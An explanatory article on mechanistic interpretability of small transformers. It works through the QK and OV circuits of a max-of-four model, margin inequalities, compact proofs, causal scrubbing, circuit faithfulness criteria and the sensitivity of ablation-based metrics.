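# What counts as a complete explanation of a small transformer: joining attention and output analysis into a proof

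## How a one-layer transformer produces an answer

A transformer is a kind of neural network that takes a sequence of symbols and scores every symbol that might come next. Most current language models are transformers. Engineers choose how the network learns, and training sets its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses to get from input to answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out that method from the network's weights and behaviour.

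Researchers have not agreed on when someone can claim to know the whole algorithm a trained network runs, or on what would show it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) offers one. An explanation has to name the variables inside the network and the causal routes by which they act, and it has to meet four conditions: it points to particular parts of the network, it is built up from simpler pieces, it predicts what the network does on fresh examples, and researchers can test it by intervening on the network. A description could meet all four conditions and still cover only part of what the network does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that an analysis may find a computation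 that does influence the behaviour and miss others that contribute to it.

Full access to the weights does not settle whether a model is fully understood either. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) rewrote very simple transformers so that every number had a readable meaning, then considered whether they "fully understood" them. They compared their position to looking at the weights of a giant linear regression or at a large database, where the algorithm is no mystery but there is too much for anyone to hold in their head.

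Researchers now apply at least four tests to an explanation of a network: whether it still holds after deliberate changes to the network, whether it shortens a proof of the network's accuracy, whether it gives a good estimate of that accuracy, and whether an automated solver can verify it. Understanding any of these tests requires knowing the arithmetic that a transformer uses to turn an input into scores, all of which can be seen in a small enough model.

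### A model that picks the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained transformers to output the largest of four integers, each between 0 and 63. For the list 17, 52, 8, 30, the correct answer is 52. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible lists, and four was the longest length for which the researchers found it feasible to run a model on every list. Any explanation can therefore be checked against the model's true accuracy. They trained 151 models from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random lists, which is less than 2.5% of the possibilities. Average accuracy over all lists was 99.92%, so the models cannot just have stored the answers to the lists in their training data.

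Each integer is a token, the unit of input to a transformer, and the 64 possible tokens make up the vocabulary. The model stores an embedding, a vector of 32 numbers, for each token, and a position embedding of the same length for each of the four positions in the list. Without position embeddings, the model could not distinguish between the same integer in two different positions. At each position, the model adds the token's embedding to the position embedding. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which later components add their outputs.

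A single attention head is the only component that adds anything here. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a score for each pair of positions, converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, and adds up transformed copies of the vectors in proportion to those weights. Softmax exponentiates every score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. Saying that a token "attends" to another means only that it gives the other token a large weight. The unembedding, a 32 by 64 matrix, then converts the vector at the last position into 64 logits, one score for each possible output. The model's answer is the output with the highest logit.

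This model has one layer with one head, whereas most transformers have many layers with several heads in each. It is "attention-only" because it has no MLP, the fully connected, non-linear layer that usually follows each round of attention. It also lacks biases, the constants that networks usually add at each step, and its equations contain no layer normalisation, which most transformers use to rescale the residual stream. The whole model consists of 8,320 numbers, which make up the embeddings, the four 32 by 32 matrices inside the head and the unembedding.

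### From weights to logits

The four starting vectors, x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, are each a token embedding plus a position embedding. The answer comes from the last position, so the derivation can follow that position alone. Causal attention lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions, but this doesn't restrict the last position, which can draw on all four.

The head has four matrices: query (Q), key (K), value (V) and output (O). The query and key matrices give the score between the last position and position i:

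sᵢ = x₄ Q Kᵀ xᵢᵀ / √32

Softmax turns the four scores into attention weights:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄))

The value and output matrices transform each vector, and the head adds the results in those proportions to what was already in the residual stream:

final vector = x₄ + a₁x₁VO + a₂x₂VO + a₃x₃VO + a₄x₄VO

Multiplying by the unembedding U gives the logits. Because matrix multiplication distributes over addition, U can go inside the sum:

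logits = x₄U + a₁(x₁VOU) + a₂(x₂VOU) + a₃(x₃VOU) + a₄(x₄VOU)

This is the path decomposition, and it is exact. Each term follows one route from the input to the logits. The term x₄U is the direct path from the last token to the output, bypassing attention. The matrices V, O and U, with the embeddings they act on, form the OV circuit, which determines how an attended token changes each logit. The matrices Q and K, with the embeddings on either side, form the QK circuit, which determines how strongly the last token attends to each of the four tokens. The logits equal the direct path plus a sum of the OV circuit's rows weighted by the softmax of the QK scores.

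Gross and colleagues took the decomposition from Elhage and colleagues, whose 2021 work covered attention-only language models with up to two layers, typically with twelve heads in each. In the two-layer models, heads in different layers can also combine. Elhage and colleagues say that most of the mathematics was already in earlier papers, and that their new step was to use it for reverse engineering. A QK or OV circuit is a product of weight matrices. The survey by Barez and colleagues uses "circuit" in a broader sense that is at least as common, for a subset of a network's parts, with the connections between them, that together contribute to some behaviour.

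Softmax is the only nonlinear step in the calculation, and it affects only the weights aᵢ. Elhage and colleagues use this to justify studying the two circuits separately. If the model runs a second time with the attention weights fixed at their values from the first run, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. How much weight a token receives depends on the other tokens in the list, because the weights must sum to 1. Once its weight is set, its effect on the logits depends only on the token itself and, in a model with position embeddings, its place in the list.

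### Reading the circuits as tables

The QK and OV circuits can be computed from the weights alone by multiplying matrices. The 64 token embeddings form the rows of a 64 by 32 matrix E. The product E Q Kᵀ Eᵀ is 64 by 64, and each entry is the score, before division by √32, that one token would give another if position had no effect. The product E V O U is also 64 by 64. Its entry in row 52, column 30 is the amount that token 52 would add to the logit for 30 if it received all the attention. The entries in both tables refer to integers a person can recognise, whereas the individual coordinates of an embedding have no evident meaning.

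Position complicates this because every token the trained model handles has a place in the list. Gross and colleagues average the four position embeddings and add that average to every token embedding, leaving each position embedding as its difference from the average. Each vector xᵢ is then the sum of a token part and a position part, and because the matrices act linearly, each circuit splits the same way. The QK circuit splits into a 64 by 64 table for tokens and a 64 by 4 table for places, which shows how the attention scores for each possible last token vary with place. The OV circuit splits into a 64 by 64 table for tokens and a 4 by 64 table for places. The last token is always in fourth place, so its exact position embedding can go straight into its row when it supplies the query or the direct path. The direct path is therefore a single 64 by 64 table.

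The split loses no information, but it doesn't compress the model either. The five tables contain 12,800 numbers, more than the 8,320 weights they come from. The gap is far larger in a language model. Elhage and colleagues estimated that with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV table has about 2.5 billion entries. Writing out the tables is therefore only the start of an explanation, which also requires finding a pattern in them and establishing which parts can be left out.

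Researchers can test whether a part of the network matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activity with zero, an average, or its values on another input. The change in output shows how much the network's performance depended on the activity they removed.

### One input at a time

A table of weights covers every input, but it does not give the answer on any of them, because each token's attention weight depends on all four tokens in the list. A token's logit contribution on a given list is the amount it adds to one logit, which equals its attention weight times its OV entry for that logit.

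In the list 17, 52, 8, 30, the last token is 30, so the relevant scores are in row 30 of the QK table, under columns 17, 52, 8 and 30. The table below uses invented numbers and leaves out the position parts.

| Source | Attention weight | OV entry for 52 | Added to logit 52 | OV entry for 30 | Added to logit 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 17 | 0.05 | −2 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Token 52 | 0.80 | 20 | 16.0 | −1 | −0.8 |
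| Token 8 | 0.05 | −2 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Token 30 | 0.10 | −1 | −0.1 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Direct path from 30 | | | 0.5 | | 1.5 |
| Total | | | 16.2 | | 2.8 |

If 30 has the highest logit of the wrong answers, the model is right by 13.4. This is the margin, the correct token's logit minus the highest wrong logit, and the model is right when it is positive. Gross and colleagues use the opposite sign, wrong minus correct, so in their paper negative values favor the correct token. Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all 64 would leave the answer unchanged. The same is true of the scores that go into softmax. Adding a constant to a whole row of the QK table doesn't change the attention weights, so it only makes sense to compare scores in the same row.

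Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, make the same distinction between what holds for all inputs and what holds for one. Their model has one layer, one head and two-dimensional vectors, so they could plot every internal state on a plane. Its task is to output the most recent even number whenever a plus sign appears. They computed the query-key scores among all 96 combinations of 12 tokens and 8 positions without choosing a sequence. Plus signs gave higher scores to even numbers than to odd ones, and to later positions than to earlier ones. To compute actual attention weights, they had to put one token in each position. On the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, the final plus sign attended to the 6, and the model correctly gave 6 as the next token. This model has an MLP, so it lacks the fixed table from attended token to logits that the maximum-of-four model has.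 Mahajne and Moldwin instead mapped which output the later layers would favour at each point of the plane.

### Why one circuit is not enough

Researchers have long disputed whether attention weights explain what a transformer does. The path decomposition shows why they may not be enough on their own. In the invented example, token 52, the maximum, receives 80% of the attention, but this leads the model to output 52 only if the OV row for 52 raises the logit for 52 above all others. If that row had 25 under output 51, it would add 0.8 × 25 = 20 to the logit for 51, and unless other terms offset this, the model would answer 51 even though its attention had not changed.

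Reading the OV table on its own is misleading in the same way. Exchanging the attention weights of 52 and 30 in the example, with every OV entry unchanged, lowers the logit for 52 to 1.5 and raises the logit for 30 to 17.5, so the margin is −16. The model then outputs the wrong token, even though every token still promotes itself.

Some errors show up only when the QK and OV circuits are read together. In a one-head model, the last token influences the answer through the attention weights and the direct path, but it cannot change what an attended token does to the logits. Elhage and colleagues found the resulting errors in language models. A head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The error isn't visible in the QK circuit alone, where both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", or in the OV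 circuit alone, where "keep" promotes both "mind" and "bay".

For the maximum-of-four model, the two circuits meet in a single inequality. Let m be the largest number in the list and w any wrong answer. Leaving out the small position tables for brevity, the model prefers m to w when

(direct path to m − direct path to w) + Σ aᵢ (OV entry of token i for m − OV entry of token i for w) > 0

The model is right on a list when the inequality holds for all 63 wrong answers. Each term in the sum is an attention weight multiplied by a difference between OV entries. A large weight on the maximum can make up for a modest difference in its OV row, and vice versa, so an explanation of why the model is right has to account for both factors.

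## Reading attention and output weights as one argument

One way to explain a small model is to compute its tables, look for patterns in them and check the patterns with simple measurements. For models that find the largest number in a list, this approach produces a one-sentence explanation: the model attends more to larger tokens and copies the tokens it attends to.

Because the tables cover every input, a pattern in them is not limited to the lists someone happened to try. The difficulty is in combining two approximate patterns to determine which answer the model gives.

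### An informal reading

Finding the maximum of a list is a beginner's exercise in mechanistic interpretability. The models in one series trained for this exercise closely resemble the maximum-of-four models, except that their lists contain two to six integers. On sample lists, the last position gives most of its attention to the largest integer, wherever it stands. In the list 46, 41, 41, for example, the last 41 attends mainly to the 46. Attention from the earlier positions looks random, which makes sense because only the output at the last position counts.

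A few sample lists cannot establish a rule, so the next step is to plot the QK table for all pairs of tokens. For the two-integer model, the plot made from token embeddings alone was unreadable. It became clear only after the last position's embedding was added to the attending token and the first position's embedding to the other token. Larger tokens then received higher scores throughout.

Expanding the product shows why position embeddings can make such a difference. With a token part and a position part on each side, the score is a sum of four products:

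score = (token · token) + (token · place) + (last place · token) + (last place · place)

Here the first item in each bracket comes from the last position and the second from the position it attends to. The unreadable token-only plot showed only the first product. A rule such as "larger tokens get more attention, whatever the last token is" requires a term that depends on the attended token and not on the last one. The third product is such a term, because the last position has the same position embedding in every list. Much of a model's preference for large tokens can therefore be in a product that the plot leaves out.

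*Legible-by-Construction* (2026), which proposes building transformers whose attention outputs have readable meanings, describes the QK circuit as already legible because anyone can plot an attention pattern and read it. This is true of the pattern on a single list, but the table for all lists can be misleading if it omits something that every real input contains.

The OV plot for the same model did not need this repair. It had a bright diagonal, meaning that each token raised its own logit more than other tokens' logits, which researchers call copying.

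### How to measure copying

A bright diagonal is easy to see in a 64 by 64 plot, but language models have many heads and vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens, so Elhage and colleagues proposed a summary based on eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the OV table is a mixture of tokens that the table only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to the mixture pushes the logits in the direction of that mixture. One version of the measure divides the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. It equals 1 when all non-zero eigenvalues are positive and −1 when they are all negative.

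*ReDeEP* (2024), which uses copying heads to help detect false statements by language models, describes the measure as the proportion of eigenvalues that are positive. Because the eigenvalues of large matrices take a lot of computation to find, *ReDeEP* instead uses an estimate based on the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so a positive trace suggests that most of them are positive. This is a rough guide, since eigenvalues of 10, −1, −1 and −1 give a trace of 7 although three of the four are negative.

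A head can have a perfect eigenvalue score without copying every token. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. Attending to A adds 1 to A's logit and 2 to B's, while attending to B adds 0 to A's logit and 1 to B's. Both eigenvalues of the resulting 2×2 table are 1, so the head gets the highest possible score, but a model that attended only to A would output B. Eigenvalues are useful for sorting through many heads, but in a toy model, checking whether the diagonal entry is the largest in every row takes little compute.

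### Measurements on 151 models

Gross and colleagues began the same way, examining the QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path of one maximum-of-four model separately. They then computed summary statistics to see whether the patterns held in all 151 models.

For the QK circuit they used singular value decomposition, which writes a table as a sum of simpler tables. Each simpler table is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, and its singular value gives its size. In the QK token table, the largest singular value averages about 7,800 and the second about 13, so one simpler table accounts for nearly everything. The QK table is therefore close to "rank one", meaning that each entry is approximately a number for its row times a number for its column.

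Each row number corresponds to a possible last token in the list, and all of them are close to 0.124. The decomposition requires their squares to sum to 1, so if all 64 were equal, each would be 1/8. The rows of the table are therefore nearly identical, and the last token has little effect on how the model distributes its attention. Each column number corresponds to a possible attended token, and these numbers rise steadily with the token's size.

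After division by √32, the attention score rises by an average of 1.236 each time the attended token increases by 1, and a straight line with this slope closely approximates the table's 4,096 entries. After softmax, each step multiplies the attention weight by e^1.236, or 3.442, so a token ten steps larger than another gets more than 200,000 times as much attention. On the list 17, 52, 8, 30, where the maximum is 22 above the next largest number, practically all the attention goes to 52.

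This QK token table is readable partly because it already includes the embedding of the last position and the average position embedding. The entries of the separate position table average only 0.31 after scaling, about a quarter of the effect of one step in token size. When Gross and colleagues set that table to zero, mean accuracy barely changed, from 0.9992 to 0.9993. Position embeddings can therefore be necessary for reading the attention scores even though the order of the list has little effect on the model.

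In the OV token table, the diagonal entry is on average 21.68 above the other entries in its row. It is the largest entry in every row except those for roughly the seven smallest tokens. This exception matters most for lists made up entirely of these tokens, because in other lists a larger token usually gets most of the attention. There are 7^4 = 2,401 such lists, or about one in 7,000 of all possible lists. A model's training set would contain only about 55 of them, so training did little to make the models copy these tokens correctly.

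The position part of the OV circuit is negligible. Entries in the direct path are also small, at about 2.54. In the model that Gross and colleagues plotted, the direct path mostly raises the logits of larger numbers regardless of the last token, which suits the task because larger numbers are more often the maximum. The direct path also slightly raises the last token's own logit.

### Working out the margin

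We can use these averages to calculate margins for an idealised model. In this model, each step up in token size multiplies the attention weight by exactly 3.442, a token with all the attention adds exactly 21.68 more to its own logit than to any other, and position has no effect. No trained model is this regular, but the idealised one shows how the measurements fit together.

In this model, before the direct path comes in, the logit for the maximum m exceeds the logit for a wrong answer w by

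21.68 × (attention on copies of m − attention on copies of w)

Tokens with any other value add the same amount to both logits, so their contributions cancel out. The wrong answer most likely to outscore the correct one is therefore another number in the list that receives a lot of attention.

Consider the list 51, 52, 51, 51. The 52 has 3.442 times the attention weight of each 51, so its share is 3.442/6.442 = 0.534. The three 51s together have the remaining 0.466. The margin is 21.68 × (0.534 − 0.466), or about 1.5. If the other three tokens are 50s instead, the 52 has 3.442² = 11.85 times the weight of each, so its share rises to 0.798 and the margin to about 12.9.

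| The other three tokens | Attention on the maximum | Margin before the direct path |
|---|---|---|
| All three are two below the maximum | 0.798 | 12.9 |
| One is one below, the others far smaller | 0.775 | 11.9 |
| Two are one below, the other far smaller | 0.632 | 5.7 |
| All three are one below the maximum | 0.534 | 1.5 |

A margin of 1.5 is smaller than a typical direct-path entry, so the direct path could decide the answer on a list like 51, 52, 51, 51. The direct path's effect on the margin is the difference between its entries for 52 and 51. This may be much less than 2.54, because a general tendency to raise larger numbers applies to both. But this list ends in 51, so the slight boost to the last token works against the correct answer.

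Only 252 of the 16,777,216 possible lists are such lists, because the maximum can be any of 63 values in any of four places. About 6% of all lists have at least one token exactly one below the maximum, but nearly all of these have only one such token and a comfortable margin in the idealised model. A model can therefore score very well on average despite a weakness in how its attention and output combine.

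### Why the two descriptions need an inequality

A model can attend most to the largest token, copy what it attends to, and still output a smaller token. This happens in the idealised model if a fifth token is added to make the list 51, 52, 51, 51, 51 and the weights stay the same. The 52 still gets more than three times as much attention as any other token, and every token still promotes itself above all others. But the four 51s together get 54% of the attention and the 52 gets 46%, so the margin is about −1.6 and the model answers 51. This list is too long for the four-token model, and Gross and colleagues trained separate models for longer lists, whose weights need not have the same slope.

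The two descriptions imply a correct answer only if the margin inequality holds. In the idealised model, the extra attention the maximum receives, multiplied by the amount by which a token promotes itself as the output, must exceed whatever the direct path adds to the wrong answer.

Gross and colleagues explain why an argument that treats attention as an arbitrary weighted average proves nothing useful about accuracy. A weighted average can be as bad as its worst item, and if the weights could be anything, all the attention might go to a token other than the maximum. The model could then be wrong on every list, so the argument guarantees an accuracy of only 0%. To guarantee more, the argument must limit the attention weights to values that the QK circuit can produce. Gross and colleagues then built formal guarantees that respect this limit, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*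 (2026) identifies as the first use of short performance proofs in mechanistic interpretability.

Researchers also rely on both circuits when they describe heads in language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head as one whose QK circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current token and whose OV circuit copies the token that came next, raising its logit. The head needs both properties to continue repeated sequences.

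Copying without the right selection also fails in practice. In a one-layer, one-head model trained on sentences with two candidate names, each name strongly raised its own logit. But the model attended about equally to both names, so it couldn't distinguish the correct name from the other.

### Where the averages are too kind

The figure of 21.68 overstates the maximum-of-four models' margin of safety because it averages over all wrong answers, and a model errs if even one wrong logit exceeds the correct one. In the one model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, they estimated that the maximum's OV entry for itself is at least 7 above the highest other entry in its row on about 96% of lists.

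They compared this lead with how much the other tokens could reduce it. For a typical token, the highest and lowest entries in its OV row are about 43 apart. In the worst case, the highest entry belongs to a wrong answer and the lowest to the correct one, so the token lowers the margin by 43 for each unit of attention. A token one below the maximum has about a third of the maximum's attention weight, so it can lower the margin by around 13, which is still more than the lead of 7. A token three below the maximum can lower it by about 1.1, and one four below by about 0.3.

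When every other token is at least three below the maximum, the contents of their OV rows hardly matter, because even three such tokens could lower the margin by only about 3.3 on the same scale. When another token is one below the maximum, the short explanation is not enough to prove the answer correct, and someone has to check the particular entries. About 6% of all lists contain such a token and average accuracy is 99.92%, so the models do well on most of these lists. The worst case is evidently uncommon, but saying that attended tokens are copied doesn't explain why.

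The slope of the attention scores varies too. In the same model it averaged 1.22 per unit of token size, with a standard deviation of 0.13. For the idealised model to get 51, 52, 51, 51 right without help from the direct path, increasing the token size by one must multiply the attention weight by more than 3, which requires a slope above 1.099. A slope one standard deviation below the average is 1.09, which is just too low. Attention also favours large numbers more strongly for some last tokens than for others, and replacing the whole table with one straight line removes this variation.

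### What the reading leaves unproved

The reading is good evidence that the models use size-based attention and copying, but it doesn't establish their accuracy and explains only some of their mistakes. An average accuracy of 99.92% means errors on about 13,400 lists. The averages reveal two weak spots, lists made up of the seven smallest tokens and lists with three tokens one below the maximum. Together these cover about 2,600 lists, so even if a model failed on all of them, most of the average number of errors would remain unexplained. A few weak models may account for much of that average, because the standard deviation of accuracy between models, 0.15 percentage points, is larger than the average error rate of 0.08%.

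Treating the QK table as rank one also discards a remainder. Its largest singular value is only 13, compared with 7,800 for the part that is kept, but it could still shift two scores in the same row relative to each other by as much as √2 × 13 ≈ 18, or 3.3 after division by √32. A shift that large would outweigh more than two steps in token size. The actual shifts may be far smaller, but the singular values alone don't rule out that the remainder reverses the order of two nearby tokens.

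Setting the position table to zero has a similar limitation. Average accuracy stays the same, which is good evidence that the models do not depend on order, but some individual answers could still change if the corrections and new errors roughly cancelled out.

The largest gap is how the OV circuit copies. Its token table is 64 by 64, but everything passes through vectors of 32 numbers, so the table cannot be a clean diagonal with zeros everywhere else. Each token has to affect other logits as well as its own. Copying is still possible. If the tokens were points spaced around a circle, for example, two numbers per token would be enough for each one to match itself better than any other. But this is only one way copying could work, and we can't tell from the bright diagonal which arrangement a trained model uses.

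Gross and colleagues had a short description for QK but could not find one for the OV table, so they had to check the copying by multiplying out the matrices and inspecting the entries. *Legible-by-Construction* calls the OV circuit the opaque half of attention, because nothing makes the coordinates of the vectors it moves match anything a person could name. In the maximum-of-four model, a person can read any token's effect on any logit, but nobody has found a simple rule that generates these effects.

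## Testing an explanation by changing the network

Gross and colleagues tested an explanation by setting the position table of the maximum-of-four models to zero, and found that average accuracy hardly changed. Many researchers consider an explanation good enough when it correctly predicts how the network responds to deliberate changes, or interventions, like this one.

The main argument for this standard is that a network can contain information it never uses. In the maximum-of-four model, the residual stream at the last position always includes the last token's embedding, so someone could recover that token from the stream on every list. But the answer may not depend on the embedding. Replacing the embedding on its way to the output, and leaving everything else alone, would show whether it does.

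Researchers can also use interventions on models far too large to run on every input, because interventions require only running the network with some of its activity altered, not proving a theorem about it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested explanations this way in language models with up to about 8 billion weights.

### Causal scrubbing

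In 2022 an AI safety organisation turned the idea into a general procedure. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* starts from a precise hypothesis about the network and makes every replacement that the hypothesis implies should be harmless:

1. Write the explanation as a small program and match each of its steps to a part of the network. Any part without a match counts as irrelevant.
2. For each matched part, find the inputs on which the program's step gives the same value. If the hypothesis is right, the part's activity on any of these inputs is interchangeable.
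3. Choose an input and work backwards from the output. Replace the activity of each matched part with its activity on a random interchangeable input, and the activity of irrelevant parts with their activity on any random input.
4. Repeat this for many inputs and measure how much of the network's performance is left.

One hypothesis about the maximum-of-four model is that the attention head's output depends only on the largest number and the direct path is irrelevant. To test this on 17, 52, 8, 30, we could replace the head's output with its output on 9, 44, 52, 3, which has the same maximum, and replace the direct path's output with its output on 61, 2, 5, 12. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still answer 52. A hypothesis that also covers how the head finds the maximum would permit further swaps inside the head, so the test is usually harder for a more detailed explanation.

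Redwood Research replaces a part's activity with its activity on other inputs, where earlier work often used zeros or averages. It reasons that "this part doesn't matter" usually means that the part carries no relevant information about the particular input, not that someone could delete it. Later parts of the network may still rely on the part's usual level of activity, which zeros would remove. Activity from another real input keeps that level and breaks only the link with the input in question.

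### The parenthesis-balancing model

Redwood Research tried the method on a transformer with three layers of two heads each, which classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model classifies random strings correctly 99.99% of the time. According to the hypothesis, two heads check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and contains equal numbers of open and close parentheses. A third head checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. More detailed versions of the hypothesis also specify how each check works.

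| Hypothesis | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Which heads make which check | 93% |
| The same, plus how the first two heads make theirs | 88% |
| The same, plus how the third head makes its check | 84% |
| All of these together | 72% |

The percentages are based on loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. The original model's loss counts as 100%, and the loss after shuffling the labels at random counts as 0%. This scale makes 72% sound better than it is. The network altered to test the full hypothesis had a loss of 1.22, while a model that ignored the string and always gave the same probability could reach about 0.57, because only 26% of the strings are balanced. The altered network still classified 82% of strings correctly, but its loss was high because it was very confident when it was wrong.

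A slightly wrong hypothesis can also score well. An early version left out the check on the first parenthesis and scored 88%, and adding the check raised the score to 93%. The researchers could not have known from the 88% alone that something was missing. The two checks usually agree on random strings, and causal scrubbing cannot separate two features that always agree on the data.

Adding detail to an explanation should normally lower its score, because it permits more swaps, but in one case the score rose from 77% to 84%. The researchers concluded that this was not a genuine improvement, and that the score rose because drawing pieces of the third head's input from separate strings had diluted signals that were causing errors. They suggested letting an adversary choose which of the permitted swaps to make together.

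The method did help improve an explanation of induction heads, the heads that continue repeated sequences, in a two-layer language model. The textbook explanation preserved only 35% of performance. A revised explanation, which let the heads match up to three consecutive tokens and allowed information through several extra routes, preserved 86%.

In later comments on the post, one of the authors regretted having thought they knew how to interpret these percentages. Buck Shlegeris commented that the team decided to give up interpretability research because of the poor scores. A reply pointed out that causal scrubbing had confirmed explanations of other toy models, including one that does modular arithmetic. The poor scores are at least evidence that the test can reject an explanation, which a few suggestive attention plots cannot do.

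### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Causal scrubbing tests a whole hypothesis at once. A more common approach is to pick out a circuit, which is a subset of the network's parts, and test whether it performs a given task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) did this for GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The task was to supply the next name in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object.

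Their circuit of 26 attention heads finds the names, rules out the one that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. The last step depends on attention and output together, as in the maximum-of-four model. "Name mover" heads attend mostly to the indirect object and copy whatever name they attend to. When the researchers fed a name straight through these heads' output weights, that name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

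Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria:

- Faithfulness: the circuit performs the task as well as the whole model.
- Completeness: the circuit contains all the parts that the model uses for the task.
- Minimality: the circuit contains no parts that are irrelevant to the task.

To run the circuit alone, they replaced the activity of every head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but removes the information about which name appears twice. They then measured the logit difference (the correct name's logit minus the other name's) and compared it with the full model's.

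Completeness is harder to establish than faithfulness because networks contain redundant components. GPT-2 small has "backup" name movers, which start copying the correct name only when someone removes the ordinary ones. A circuit without these backups could match the full model perfectly until someone removes the same ordinary name movers from both, after which only the full model would recover.

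Wang and colleagues report that their circuit fails the most demanding of their tests. They also never intervened on the MLPs while testing the circuit, even though the model could not do the task at all when they removed every MLP after the first layer. The circuit explains how the heads move names around with the MLPs' help, but not what the MLPs contribute.

### Matching a program to a network

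Causal scrubbing tests whether swaps that should be harmless actually are. Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues developed from 2021, also uses swaps that should change the answer. The researcher writes a high-level program, assigns each of its variables to a part of the network, and makes corresponding changes in the program and the network. The program is a good abstraction of the network if both respond in the same way.

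For the maximum-of-four model, the program might have one variable, the largest number, which we match to the attention head's output at the last position. We run the network on 17, 52, 8, 30 but replace the head's output with its output on 40, 3, 61, 9. The equivalent change in the program sets the variable to 61, so the program outputs 61. The network passes if it also outputs 61, even though its direct path still carries the 30 from the first list. Repeating this over many pairs of lists gives the rate at which the network and the program agree.

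A swap that changes the answer in a predicted way is stronger evidence than one that leaves it unchanged, since an answer can stay the same for many reasons. The method's weakness is that someone must first choose the program and the matching parts. *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that testing the wrong ones can miss a real causal structure.

### A recent end-to-end account

*Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, PLOS ONE, 2026) uses these methods to study a transformer that learns small functions from its prompt and applies them to new arguments. A prompt might define A as red, B as blue and D as pink, and give "B S D = pink blue pink" as an example of the function S. The model has to work out "A S B". The example shows that S outputs the colour of the third symbol, then the first, then the third again, so the answer is "blue red blue".

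The model has an encoder, which processes the prompt, and a decoder, which writes the answer. Each has two layers of eight attention heads. After training on 10,000 prompts, the model answered 94% of 2,000 new ones correctly. Tang and colleagues traced the answer back from the logits. At each step, they replaced heads' activity with averages to see which heads mattered.

They found that the model turns the function into a list of positions. Some heads label each colour in the example with the position of its symbol, so "pink blue pink" is labelled third, first, third. Other heads label each colour with its symbol's position in the question, so red is first and blue is third. An output head then matches the two sets of labels. Its QK circuit finds the colour whose position in the question is next on the list, and its OV circuit copies that colour to the output.

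To test this, Tang and colleagues swapped the position information of the two symbols in the question and left the list of positions alone. The output head's attention moved to the other colour, as the explanation predicts, while random shuffles of the position information had no such systematic effect. The final answers changed much less, with accuracy falling only from 94% to 76%, even though the swap should have changed nearly every answer that depends on the order of two arguments.

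The researchers attribute this to other heads that perform the same functions. Removing any single head made little difference to performance. They had deliberately looked for a "minimal sufficient circuit", which leaves out duplicates, so the circuit would fail Wang and colleagues' criterion of completeness. They also set the MLPs aside. The study is good evidence that the model uses the mechanism they describe, but the 76% shows that the named heads are not the whole mechanism.

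The mechanism seems to occur in more than one model. The same approach revealed a similar circuit in a second model, which had three layers in each half, used more complicated functions and reached 96.0% accuracy. The account also fits a failure of the original model, whose performance drops to chance when the function symbol moves from second place to first, so that "A S B" becomes "S A B". This makes sense if the model counts positions relative to the function symbol in a way that depends on that symbol being second.

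### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Wang and colleagues' circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit with small changes to the method. This percentage rose when they replaced activity on individual connections between parts instead of the whole output of a part. It fell when they replaced activity at every word position instead of only at positions outside the circuit. It also tended to fall when the replacement activity came from single sentences instead of an average.

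Some combinations gave scores above 100%, which means the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does. Others gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit favours the wrong name. The combination that best represents the original hypothesis, with individual connections at particular positions, had a median score well over 100%.

The faithfulness score also depends on whether percentages are calculated before or after averaging. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 5 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 4 and 1. Averaging first gives 2.5 divided by 2.55, or 98%, even though the circuit matches the model on neither sentence. Taking a percentage for each sentence gives 80% and 1,000%, which average to 540%. Miller and colleagues found this problem in the real data, where a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded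 that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual sentences.

Defenders of intervention can reply that different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues themselves give a clear example, a tiny transformer whose weights are compiled from a simple program rather than trained. It computes the proportion of x's so far in a string. One connection carries only position information, which is the same for every string. Swapping the connection's activity between strings therefore changes nothing, so it can be left out of the circuit, but setting it to zero destroys the position information, so under that test it must be included. In earlier work, three automatic methods had appeared to miss part of the correct circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once the "correct" circuit and the search used the same kind of ablation.

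The reply works when a researcher says which question the ablation is meant to answer. But choices unrelated to that question, such as how many sentences to average over, also changed the score, and the reply does not cover them.

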